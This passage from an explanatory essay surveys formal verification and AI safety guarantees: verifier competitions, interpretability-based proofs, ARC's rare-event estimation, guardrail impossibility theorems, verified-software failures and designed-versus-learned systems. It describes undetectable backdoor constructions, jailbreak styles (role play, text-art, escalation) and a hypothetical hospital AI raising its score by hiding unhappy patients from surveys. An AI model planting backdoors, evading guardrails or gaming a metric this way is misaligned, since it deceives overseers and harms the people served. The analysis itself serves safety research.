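The verifiers themselves can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a counterexample without supplying a valid one. The organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs that other software can check. Such proofs would make it easier to rely on tools like Vibecheck, which Bak and Wehbe, two researchers at Stony Brook University, built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It came second, solving 3,108 problems with no recorded errors.

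### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

General-purpose verifiers work without anyone understanding what the network is doing, but researchers who do understand it may be able to find a much shorter proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 tiny transformers trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention layer and no other hidden layers.

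Gross and colleagues found that the networks give more attention to larger numbers and then copy the number that gets the most. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. They wrote proofs that used this explanation to different degrees. Each proof establishes a minimum for the network's accuracy over all possible inputs. The table gives averages for the 151 networks.

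| Proof | What it uses | Proven accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest | Nothing; it runs the network on all 16.8 million lists | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Intermediate | The network's division into separate paths | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Short | Most of the explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |

The intermediate proof examines only lists with at most three different numbers and uses the network's structure to extend the result to all other lists. It needs about four million times less computation than the longest proof. It still guarantees high accuracy, but it allows nearly 60 times as many errors as the networks actually make.

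The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because they rely on an incomplete explanation of the network. The weights contain small irregularities that look like noise, and a proof has to allow for the worst way these could combine. In the list 39, 39, 39, 40, for example, the 40 gets only about 53% of the attention, so a fairly small error in the wrong direction could change the answer. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of unexplained errors as a key obstacle to short proofs.

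Guarantees would be harder to prove for a language model than for a small network that can be tested on every possible input. Nobody can test a language model that way, so a proof would have to rely on an explanation of how the model works, and the available explanations leave a lot out. Even in OpenAI's weight-sparse model, most of the remaining weights had no short, reliable rule to describe them.

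### Estimating rare behaviour from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, is trying to avoid these worst-case assumptions by looking for good estimates instead of proofs. It wants to estimate directly from a network's weights how often the network will do something dangerous, even if the behaviour has never appeared in a test.

A single neuron shows how this is possible. If its input z follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of ReLU(z) is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 100 random samples would typically be off by about 0.06. Later layers are harder because a ReLU's output doesn't follow a bell curve. ARC's method, *cumulant propagation*, therefore carries forward the means, variances and covariances, along with numbers that describe how far the values depart from a bell curve.

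Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, tested this on untrained networks with 256 neurons in each layer, random weights and random inputs. With four hidden layers, the best versions of the method were about 10 to 100 times as efficient as sampling, measured in arithmetic operations. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues also proved that the method beats sampling on average for random networks of any fixed depth, if the layers are wide enough and the required accuracy is high enough. The proof covers networks that use polynomials in place of ReLU.

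The method's advantage over sampling was greatest for rare events. In one experiment, the event was an output above a high threshold, and the method used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. An event much rarer than one in 5,695 usually won't appear in that many samples, so sampling is useless for estimating its probability. The method's typical error was less than 30% for probabilities about 100 times lower, or roughly one in 570,000.

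ARC hopes eventually to train networks to reduce the estimated probability of a catastrophe. Ordinary training can't correct for a disaster that never occurs in the training data, but a calculation from the weights might reveal it. In a first demonstration, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. The method worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

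The main difficulty is that training gives weights a structure that random weights lack. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that departures from a bell curve that hardly matter in a random network can become important in a trained one. ARC proposes to monitor training and record each new piece of structure as it appears, but it doesn't yet have a working method. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* adds that the estimates usually rest on a chain of unproven assumptions, such as treating two quantities as independent. The estimates don't guarantee a limit on a particular network's failure rate. Somebody would also have to define a catastrophe mathematically, and ARC has done little work on that recently.

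Other methods already work on trained language models, with smaller gains. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied small models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. A later talk on that work, *Low probability estimation*, reports that methods using the model's internals beat simple sampling. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri estimated how often Qwen 3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, shows rare harmful behaviour. They blended the model with a less safe version of itself and needed 30 times fewer trials than simple sampling. That reduction could make it practical to test for a behaviour that occurs once in a million trials, but testing for one that occurs once in a billion would still take about 100 million trials.

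### Backdoors that nobody can find

All of these methods are harder to use if someone has hidden something in the network. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a client who pays a dishonest company to train a network. The company wants to include a *backdoor*, a secret way to change the network's answer by slightly changing the input.

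One of their constructions works with any network. It uses a *digital signature*, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a part that checks whether fine details of the input, such as the last digits of the pixel values, form a valid signature for the rest of the input. If they do, the network gives the answer the company wants. Unless the client can forge signatures, no feasible amount of testing will find an input that triggers the backdoor. But someone who examines the weights might notice the extra part.

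Another construction hides the backdoor even from a client who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to certain simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training doesn't change. The company hides a secret pattern in these numbers. Telling them apart from random numbers without the pattern would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve.

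A sound verifier will never certify that a backdoored network is robust to small changes, because it isn't. If the verifier is also fast, it can't distinguish the backdoored network from one of the same kind without a backdoor, so it must almost always fail to certify that one too. For these networks, then, no fast and sound verifier can reliably certify robustness to changes as large as those the backdoor uses, even when the network is robust.

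The result doesn't show that ordinary training produces backdoors, or that backdoors are undetectable in every kind of network. Engineers can still certify networks trained to make proofs easier, as the competition shows. The second construction also depends on the company choosing the random numbers, so a client who supplied them and checked that the company used them could block it. A client may also be able to limit the damage from a backdoor without detecting it. For example, a monitor that makes a car keep a safe braking distance works whatever the driving network contains, provided the network can't bypass it.

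A similar problem is one reason the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to observe the whole of training. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn more from its code than from its outputs. In the worst case, someone could do this to a network, and studying the finished weights would then be hopeless.

### What theorems about guardrails rule out

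*Guardrails* are the filters and rules that developers put around a model to block forbidden requests or answers. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) argues that no finite set of guardrails can be completely robust. The argument is based on a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any reliable set of mathematical rules leaves some truths unproved.

The proof concerns statements of the form "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a forbidden prompt. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts but only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, so for any n, infinitely many of these statements are true. A program can search through forbidden prompts and possible proofs until a checker accepts a proof of such a statement, and then output that x. This program needs only a fixed set of instructions and the number n, which takes just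 20 bits to write when n is a million, so for large n the program is shorter than n bits. If its search succeeded, it would output x, and the checker would have accepted a proof of a false statement. A reliable checker therefore never accepts a proof of any of these statements when n is large.

Vassilev's proof shows that some facts about the shortest program for a prompt can't be proved. But a guardrail only has to determine whether a prompt breaks the policy, which doesn't require those facts. If the policy is to block every prompt containing the word "bomb", a simple filter enforces it perfectly, even though the theorem applies to that policy too. The search in the proof, as Vassilev writes it, also goes through the forbidden prompts one by one, which assumes some way to recognise them. Vassilev's conclusion that some harmful prompt will evade any policy therefore doesn't follow from the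 proof.

Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which limit the length of prompts. The number of possible prompts is therefore finite, and a huge table could in principle list every forbidden one. One of the two cases in this proof relies on the checker failing to prove a false statement, as a good checker should.

The practical warning is better supported. Vassilev describes attacks that hide a harmful request in role play, pictures made of text characters, or a gradually escalating conversation. Policies about harm depend on meaning and context, so it is hard to foresee every phrasing of a forbidden request. The theorem doesn't show how to construct such an attack. Vassilev recommends that developers keep searching for new attacks and updating their guardrails.

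*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) shows that if a model can produce any finite text, a program can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. A length limit meets this condition, but by Rice's theorem, a ban on writing programs that would ever delete a user's files does not. When no algorithm can decide what a policy forbids, a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. If it wrongly blocked only a finite number, programmers could list them as exceptions and would then have a perfect guard. The result doesn't show how often mistakes happen in practice, or that guardrails are ineffective.

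*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents that run programs. No finite blacklist can contain every program with a given dangerous behaviour, because anyone can add a useless line to a listed program and get a new program that does the same thing. A finite list of permitted programs excludes every dangerous program if each program on it is safe, but it also excludes most useful ones.

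## What correct components leave unproved

Engineers can often prove that a designed part is correct, and AI now writes many of the proofs. But a system can fail even when every proof is right, because the people who wrote the specifications may have left something out or misjudged the conditions in which the parts would run.

### Four places where a system can fail

In *Problem Structure and Dependable Architecture*, the software researcher Michael Jackson (2004) separates the machine that engineers build from the part of the world it is meant to affect. The two meet at an interface of sensors, buttons and motors. Jackson lists four kinds of mistake that can make the system undependable. The table applies them to a lift whose doors must stay shut between floors.

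| Mistake | Example in a lift | What a proof can do |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement misunderstood | The owners also wanted firefighters to be able to open the doors between floors | Nothing, because it takes the requirement as given |
| World misunderstood | The designers believed that the floor sensor signals only when the lift is level with a floor, but vibration also triggers it | Make the belief explicit, but not show that it is true |
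| Wrong behaviour at the interface | The specification tells the controller to open the doors at every sensor signal, even when the lift is passing a floor | Expose the mistake, if someone has also formalised the requirement and the world |
| Internal error | The code confuses two floor numbers | Remove it |

Let S be the specification of the machine's behaviour at the interface, W the assumptions about the world, and R the requirement. An ordinary proof of correctness shows that the program satisfies S. A further proof can show that

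S and W together imply R

For the lift, this further proof would fail, because a lift that opens its doors at every signal will sometimes open them while moving. The engineers would discover the mistake before they built anything. But no proof can show that W is true of a real lift shaft, or that R is what the owners and passengers wanted. Most software proofs don't include R, so they also leave any mistake in S undetected.

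### Where verified software still failed

seL4, the operating system core that withstood expert attacks in the HACMS programme, has about 8,700 lines of C code. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts its original proof, from 2009, at about 200,000 lines and 20 person-years of work, or roughly 23 lines of proof for each line of code. The proof showed that the C code does what a more abstract specification requires. It assumed that the compiler, the hardware and several hundred lines of assembly code were correct.

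CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of the program. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested it and other compilers by compiling randomly generated C programs with several compilers and comparing the results. Any disagreement meant that at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, silently produced wrong code for some valid program.

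CompCert's wrong code came from its front end, which nobody had proved correct at the time. Yang and colleagues also found a fault in its model of the PowerPC processor. The model put no limit on a number that has to fit into 16 bits, so CompCert produced an instruction containing −44,432, which is below the minimum of −32,768. The next tool in the process rejected the instruction. This was a mistake about the world, which for a compiler includes the processor. They then used about six years of processor time to test the version under development in early 2011 and found no wrong code. No other compiler in the study did as well, which is strong evidence that proof removes internal errors.

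Programs that run on several computers at once depend on more things outside their code. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three such systems with proofs and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unproved code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. For example, one system's proof assumed that no message arrives twice, but the network could deliver duplicates. Three bugs were in specifications. The other two were in the tools that ran the verification, and one of these could make a tool report success after the prover had crashed. The study found no bugs in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, although these are hard to get right.

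Recent cases follow the same pattern. Ten AI agents wrote a file compression program in Lean and proved it correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes testing the program by running it 105 million times with Claude's help. The test found no memory errors in the application code. It did find two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program relies on.

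Code can calculate correctly and still be insecure because it lacks a check. Symbolic Software (2026) reported five problems in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company that specialises in formally verified code. One problem was in a library that lets two parties combine their keys into a shared secret. For a few special inputs, the correct result is all zeros, so an attacker who sends one of those inputs knows the secret. The relevant standard requires programs to stop if the result is zero, but the library omitted this check. A proof that the arithmetic is correct would not have revealed the omission, because the arithmetic was correct. Symbolic Software is one side of a public dispute, and according to its *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), Cryspen responded with an article on the strengths and limits of formal verification.

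Sometimes a proof covers a model of the program instead of the program that runs. Category Labs, which is verifying parts of a blockchain called Monad, found that such a proof can catch mistakes in a design but miss places where the C++ code departs from it. When it proved properties of the code itself, it found a fault that an ordinary review by Claude had missed. FlashProve, a system for proving which language model produced a given reply, has the same weakness. It consists of a paper, a protocol in Lean and a set of working programs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve's developers won't promise that all three match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

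### Proofs for 123 existing libraries

Until recently, proofs were too expensive for all but a few small, critical programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with Theorem, a verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries. None of these libraries had been written with proof in mind.

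The project started from *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library many automatically generated inputs and watch for crashes. Claude turned each test into a formal statement that covers every input instead of a sample. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the program must exit normally on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all. Claude then wrote proofs, and the small kernel of the Rocq proof assistant checked them.

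The statements are about the compiled program, which consists of instructions for a type of processor called RISC-V. Readers of these proofs therefore don't have to trust the compiler, unlike readers of the original seL4 proof, but they still have to trust the statements, the models of the processor and of Linux, and Rocq's proof-checking kernel.

The work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines, roughly 900 times the length of seL4's. A program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines. The comparison with seL4 isn't like for like, because the seL4 proof covers everything the kernel is supposed to do, while most of Claude's proofs show only that the software is free of crashes and similar faults.

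Attempting the proofs exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzz tests had missed, and Claude wrote repairs for them. One was a security flaw in libexpat, a popular library for reading structured text. РБК-Україна's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* lists several more, including one in an image decoder that appeared only with nearly 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, and another that depended on the order in which a program used its files. A proof has to cover these situations even though the random inputs used in fuzz tests are unlikely to produce them.

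Anthropic acknowledges that the guarantee has limits. It covers 239 points at which a program can call the libraries, not every function they contain. It assumes that the program runs in a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, on a modelled machine. Most phones and computers use other processors, so they run different compiled code. A library can also satisfy the guarantee and still give wrong answers. For example, a decompression program that returned an empty file for every input would never crash.

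For one program, OpenNET reports a stronger proof by Claude, which shows that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a standard compression method, conforms to the public document that defines its format. The empty-file program would fail that test. But such a proof is possible only because people had already agreed on exactly what the format should be.

### Knowing which rule to prove

Nobody wants a program to crash, so the same statement could be used for all 123 libraries. Most other mistakes are harder to define. A *logic bug* is a violation of a rule that a particular program should follow, and programmers often don't write these rules down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes an experiment that gives some idea of how much finding these bugs depends on knowing the rule.

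The researchers collected 21 known logic bugs in four pieces of software, including the database SQLite, and gave Claude Mythos 5 the code as it was before the bugs were fixed. In some trials they also gave it the rule that the bug broke, and in others it had to infer the rule from the code. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that when the model tried to write an informal proof that the code was correct, it found all 21 bugs with the rule and only 8 without it. With ordinary code review, it found 20 with the rule and 11 without it.

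Part of this difference comes from the design of the experiment. The researchers chose each rule because they knew that the code broke it, so the rule was a strong hint about where to look. A programmer who writes specifications in advance doesn't have that hint. Models are also getting better at inferring rules. Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the 21 bugs by code review without being given any rules. It may have remembered some of these bugs from its training, but it also found 5 of the 9 that no model recognised when asked about them without the code.

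If programmers misunderstood what users wanted, a specification inferred from their code will probably repeat the mistake. A proof would then show only that the program always follows the mistaken specification. To find the mistake, someone has to check the specification against a source other than the code, such as a published standard or what users say they want. Even that may not be enough because, as Metz points out in *Cyber Defence*, designers can't foresee everything that will happen once people start using an application.

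The size of the specification gap depends heavily on the task. For compression, a public standard defines correct behavior almost completely. For a robot told to tidy a kitchen, no document defines which papers are rubbish, how much noise is acceptable at night, or whether a half-finished jigsaw counts as mess. AI can make proofs about the robot's software easier to produce and can suggest cases that its designers forgot. People still have to decide what they want in those cases, and they may disagree.

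### When contracts fit together

A large system needs a proof about how its parts combine. Suppose each part i has a contract with an assumption Aᵢ about its inputs and a guarantee Gᵢ about its outputs. A chain of parts works if its first input satisfies A₁ and each guarantee is strong enough for the next assumption:

G₁ implies A₂, G₂ implies A₃, and so on

The monitor in the earlier car example allowed full acceleration only if the obstacle was at least 43.2 metres away, and its proof assumed that the measured distance was exact. Suppose the distance sensor guarantees only that each reading is within 1 metre of the truth. Both parts can then meet their contracts, but the monitor could still allow full acceleration when the obstacle is too close, because a reading of 43.5 metres could come from an obstacle 42.5 metres away. If the engineers change the monitor to require a reading of at least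 44.2 metres, the proof holds again.

Loops need more care, because two contracts can each depend on the other. For example, a ship's estimator may be accurate as long as the ship stays within range of a beacon, while its controller keeps the ship in range as long as the estimates are accurate. If the ship starts out of range with a bad estimate, it can stay lost forever without either part breaking its contract, because neither assumption is ever true. A valid proof has to show that the ship starts in range with an accurate estimate. It also needs contracts which guarantee that if both conditions have held up to one step, they will hold at the next, so that the proof covers every later step, as an invariant does.

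Some guarantees hold only with a stated probability. Let Fᵢ be the event that part i breaks its contract, which means that its assumption was true but its guarantee was not. For five parts,

P(at least one part breaks its contract) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂) + P(F₃) + P(F₄) + P(F₅)

If each of the five parts has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing per journey, the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum, 5 in 10,000. This holds whether or not the failures are independent, because a journey on which two parts fail is counted twice, which can only make the bound too high. If each chance is exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance that at least one part fails is about 4.999 in 10,000 when failures are independent and 1 in 10,000 when all five parts always fail together. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua needed an assumption about dependence because they were bounding the chance that several things go wrong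 at once. The sum doesn't need one, but it grows with the number of parts, and with 10,000 parts of this quality it reaches 1, so it no longer guarantees anything.

The bound also covers only the failures that the contracts describe. Suppose two programs share a processor and each guarantees to use no more than 60% of the processor's time. If both need their full 60%, they keep their contracts but need 120% between them, so one will miss its deadlines. No contract was broken in the car that ignored a 40% chance of a pedestrian either, and in Doyle's example the estimator and controller were each the best possible.

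Security settings provide real cases. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes a search of 25 open-source projects for unnecessarily exposed code. Claude found 61 combinations of settings that weakened protections that apply before login. In one program, a setting required clients to prove their identity with a certificate. Another setting was meant only to delay that check, but it switched it off. The program accepted both settings without a warning, and nobody noticed for more than 20 years. The 25 projects had more than 17,000 options, an average of about 680 each. A program with 680 options has about 230,000 pairs, so people are unlikely to have considered every one.

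Jackson expects this sort of difficulty, and notes that much of a system's complexity comes from interactions between the smaller problems into which designers divide it. Suppose one part of a lift's controller takes passengers to the nearest floor when the power fails, and another stops the lift immediately when a cable is damaged. Each part could be correct, yet they give opposite commands if both emergencies happen at once. Jackson advises designers to rank functions by importance and make the most important ones the most dependable, so that an emergency shut-off takes priority over a command to record data. Designers have to choose this ranking for the whole lift, and can't derive it from the contracts of the parts.

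### Correct parts and a harmful plan

The same problem is much more serious for general AI. In the discussion of Mayer's plan, Byrnes described what he called a very obvious way for a designed system to fail. The world model models the world, the planner plans, the value function calculates how desirable each outcome is, and the system as a whole makes and carries out a plan to wipe out humanity.

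This could happen in a milder form without a fault in any part. Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to raise its patient satisfaction score. The world model correctly predicts that the score will rise if dissatisfied patients never receive the survey. The value function correctly calculates the new score, and the planner correctly selects the plan with the highest value. The hospital ends up knowing less about its patients, even though every part met its specification.

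In Jackson's terms, the designers misunderstood the requirement. If they had been able to state exactly what the hospital wanted, they could have tried to prove that the combined system would achieve it, and their failure would have revealed the problem. Byrnes's argument is therefore an objection to proving only that the parts are correct, rather than to contracts as such, and a reminder that nobody has an exact statement of the requirement for the whole.

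The reasons Byrnes gave for why learned knowledge would be hard to read also make it hard to build a better value function. People may not be able to tell what the system's goals refer to or how it will apply them in unfamiliar situations. A proof that the value function multiplies and adds correctly doesn't help with either problem.

Mayer accepted that a deep understanding of intelligence wouldn't automatically make a system safe, but expected it to make safety a much more tractable problem, especially for a system with one narrow task. For example, designers might prove that a self-modifying system would never make a change that it predicted would leave it worse off by its current goals.

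Byrnes compared this hope to that of someone who doesn't understand string theory but expects that understanding it would show them how to build a perpetual motion machine. General principles rule out such a machine, whatever the details of the theory. The comparison is too strong, because conservation of energy is a well-tested law and Byrnes doesn't offer a comparably strong principle to show that safe designs are impossible. His narrower point, that the format of a system's knowledge has little to do with what makes an action manipulative, is more convincing.

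Another participant pointed out an advantage of design. Training can produce a system that pursues a different goal from the one its developers intended, because many goals would have led to the same good behaviour in training. If people designed the planner themselves, it could take its goal as an explicit input, and they would know which goal it was pursuing. A further commenter agreed that this would be an advance. But designers would still have to predict how the system would apply that goal in new situations, and whether its interpretation would change as it learned.

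Mayer's reply therefore works best for properties that designers can define by looking at the machine. They could try to prove that the planner stops after a fixed number of steps, that it can't rewrite its value function, or that every message it sends passes through a filter. These guarantees would be useful and are harder to obtain if the planner is somewhere inside a large trained network. The reply is much weaker for properties that depend on what an action means to people, because a proof that every message passes through the filter doesn't show that the filter can recognise manipulation.

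### Modelling the physical world

Even an exact requirement would not be enough without a good model of the world. Byrnes told Mayer that nobody can prove what a general AI system will do in the real world, because the formal proof system won't contain the real world. Andrew Dickson argues this at greater length in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof follows from a complete set of rules about symbols, and physics, chemistry and biology have no such set for the situations that matter most. Even if they did, Dickson argues, nobody could collect enough accurate data about the starting conditions to prove much about what would happen next.

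Guaranteed Safe AI seeks proofs relative to an explicit world model. Its supporters already accept that a proof is only as good as the model, but they disagree with Dickson about how many dangers people can model well enough. They have three main replies.

The model can be cautious instead of exact. Nobody can predict exactly how a tyre will grip a particular road, but the proof about the car needed only a lower limit on how quickly the brakes slow it. The engineers could also allow for errors in measuring the distance by adding a margin of 1 metre. This answers Dickson's objection for many engineered systems, where people can measure the important quantities and know roughly how much they vary. It doesn't work for the release of a new virus, because a model cautious enough to include every effect that biologists can't exclude would include a pandemic, so the verifier couldn't approve anything.

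Another reply is to prove something narrower. Guaranteeing that a DNA synthesiser never makes any sequence on a forbidden list requires a correct program for comparing sequences, a machine that makes only what the program allows, and protection against tampering. These aims are much more realistic than modelling how a disease spreads, which this guarantee doesn't require. But experts still have to decide which sequences belong on the list, and a customer might order harmless-looking fragments from several suppliers and join them together. The customer would then have the pathogen even though every synthesiser's guarantee held. Preventing that requires a rule for all the suppliers together, which brings back the problem of composition.

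The remaining option is to check the model while the system is running. If observations stop matching the model's predictions, a backup takes over or the system stops. For example, suppose a car's model assumes that the brakes can slow it by at least 3 metres per second squared. The car can measure its deceleration whenever it brakes gently, and drive more slowly if it decelerates less than the model predicts. These checks are valuable when signs of trouble appear early enough to react.

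A monitor can detect that the model is wrong too late to prevent a crash. At 20 metres per second, the model predicts that the car can stop within 66.7 metres. Suppose the car has to make an emergency stop for an obstacle at that distance just as it reaches a patch of ice, where the brakes slow it by only 1 metre per second squared. It would need 200 metres to stop, so it would hit the obstacle at about 16 metres per second. The monitor would detect the error almost immediately, but no safe action would be left. Designers can reduce this risk by including ice in the model whenever the temperature is near freezing, but only if they anticipate ice.

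## Whether designed systems can match learned ones in ability

Few people will use a designed system, however much can be proved about it, if a trained one does the same job much better. The difference in ability depends on the task. Chess provides the cleanest comparison, because programmers took a successful hand-coded system, replaced one part with a neural network and kept most of the rest.

### Chess

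The program Stockfish plays chess far better than any human. It looks ahead through possible moves and scores each position it reaches. For many years it calculated the scores with a formula that experts had written using chess concepts such as king safety.

Chess players measure strength in *Elo points*. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, a player who is D points stronger than an opponent should average this many points a game:

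1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

Segerie and Gédéon, two AI safety researchers, cite the chess program Stockfish as evidence that plain code can keep improving without becoming unmanageably long. By their count, its Elo rating rose from 2,748 to 3,528 between versions 1 and 10, while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. According to the Elo formula, version 10 should average 0.99 points a game against version 1. People can therefore write a superhuman system in readable code. Even so, Stockfish's handwritten formula for evaluating positions owed a lot to trial and error as well as to reasoning about chess, because its developers test changes in large numbers of automated games and keep those that help.

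The count stops before version 12, which made the most important change by adding a small neural network called NNUE to Stockfish. The network calculates the score from little more than where the pieces stand. Stockfish's developers trained it on millions of positions that a search had evaluated by looking some moves ahead, so it learned to estimate in one step the score a search would give.

In August 2023, Stockfish's developers deleted the handwritten formula, which made up about a quarter of the code. *Remove classical evaluation*, the note that accompanied the deletion, describes the formula as probably the best of its kind but no longer important to the program's strength. The developers had kept it for five releases, hoping it would supply ideas for the network or the search, but it never did. Its last task was to score positions where one side was already far ahead. Version 16.1,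 which dropped the formula, also introduced a second network for easily decided positions, according to Stockfish's release notes.

A copy of the program's documentation, *sf wiki exploration nnue training outer flow*, puts the old formula about 250 rating points behind the network, which means the network should average 0.81 points a game against it. The gap may somewhat overstate the advantage of learning, because the developers stopped improving the formula once they had the network. Still, the formula had already been removed when Segerie and Gédéon made their argument in 2024. Their example shows that readable code can reach superhuman strength, but a learned part then overtook it.

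The search is still designed. It uses a method called *alpha-beta*, which avoids a lot of unnecessary work. Suppose the program has found a move that leaves it 0.3 pawns ahead against the best reply. It then examines a second move and finds a reply that would leave it 1 pawn behind. The second move is worth at most −1, so the program can ignore the other replies to it. A short proof shows that this never changes the value of the best move, whatever formula or network supplies the scores. Stockfish also skips some lines of play using rules of thumb that have no such proof. Handwritten code generates the legal moves too, so a badly trained network could make Stockfish lose but couldn't make it play an illegal move.

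### Data in tables

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that black-box models are often unnecessary for data in a table with meaningful columns, such as age and blood pressure. On such data, models that people can read usually predict about as well. One of Rudin's examples is a model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. These rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring system that American courts have used.

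An algorithm found the rules in past cases, so the example is better evidence for learned content that people can read than for design from the task. It also depends on people having already chosen data columns that hold most of the relevant information. In a photograph, by contrast, each column is one colour value of one pixel, which means little alone.

Newer methods have made the claim less certain even for tables. TabPFN, a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables, beat the leading methods on many datasets of up to 10,000 rows in tests published in 2025. The tests compared it mainly with large collections of decision trees, which are also hard to read, so the results don't show how much accuracy a user would lose by choosing a short list of rules.

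### Three ways to build a driverless car

Driving has no exact rules for scoring a position, and companies still disagree about how much to design. Early driverless cars used many separate modules. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, gives the example of one model for detecting pedestrians, another for tracking cars and another for noticing when a light turns green. Waymo found such collections impossible to maintain at scale and now uses fewer, larger models that learn from data what is relevant.

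Tesla trains one network from sensors to controls. In Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, supports this approach with the example of a driver who meets a large puddle and can either go through it or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. It would be hard to write a rule for that choice, but people make it every day, so a network can learn it from their driving. *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, by qwagrox, quotes another of Elluswamy's reasons, that the interface between perception, prediction and planning is "ill-defined". The detector that couldn't pass the planner a 40% chance of a pedestrian is an example of this problem.

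Waymo's current system combines the two approaches. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the system's components pass each other learned codes, and training can adjust all of them together, as in an end-to-end system. The components also produce an explicit description of the scene, including objects, their properties and the layout of the road. Engineers can use this description to test a planned path, run simulations and grade the car's driving.

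In Waymo's cars, a separate layer checks every path against limits from physics and traffic law before the car follows it. This layer resembles the verified monitor in the Simplex design, but it is based on AI, and Waymo doesn't offer a proof that it catches every dangerous path. NVIDIA uses a similar arrangement in the new Mercedes-Benz CLA, where an end-to-end system does the main driving and a more traditional safety system runs alongside it.

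Srikanth Thirumalai, a vice-president at Waymo, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that the company had tried pure end-to-end systems but they couldn't meet its safety standard at the scale it operates at. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison, but Thirumalai gave no figures, and Axios notes that the standards Waymo favours would also protect its lead over newer rivals.

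Mobileye, which sells modular systems, predicted in an earlier essay, *Are we on the edge of a ChatGPT moment for autonomous driving*, that the end-to-end approach would reach perhaps a few hours between failures, far too short for a driverless car. That forecast now looks too pessimistic. *5 млн км без единой аварии* (2026) describes Tesla's first safety report on its robotaxis, which covers 5 million km without an injury crash. At an average of 30 km an hour, that is about 167,000 hours, far longer than Mobileye predicted, although the two measures aren't the same because most failures don't injure anyone.

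### Why crash figures can't settle the question

Waymo has by far the longest driverless record of these companies. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*. This is strong evidence that a mixed design can be safer than human drivers on the roads where it operates.

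The comparison between Tesla's and Waymo's injury records doesn't show that a mixed design is safer than an end-to-end one. Tesla's cars recorded no injuries over 5 million km, a distance over which Tesla estimates human drivers would have caused about nine. If Tesla's cars were exactly as safe as Waymo's, with 18% of the human injury rate, and injuries occurred independently, we would expect 9 × 0.18 = 1.62 injuries, and the chance of seeing none would be e^(−1.62), or about 20%. Tesla's record would therefore be unsurprising even if its cars were no safer than Waymo's, or somewhat less safe. By the rule of three, it rules out only injury rates above about a third of the human rate.

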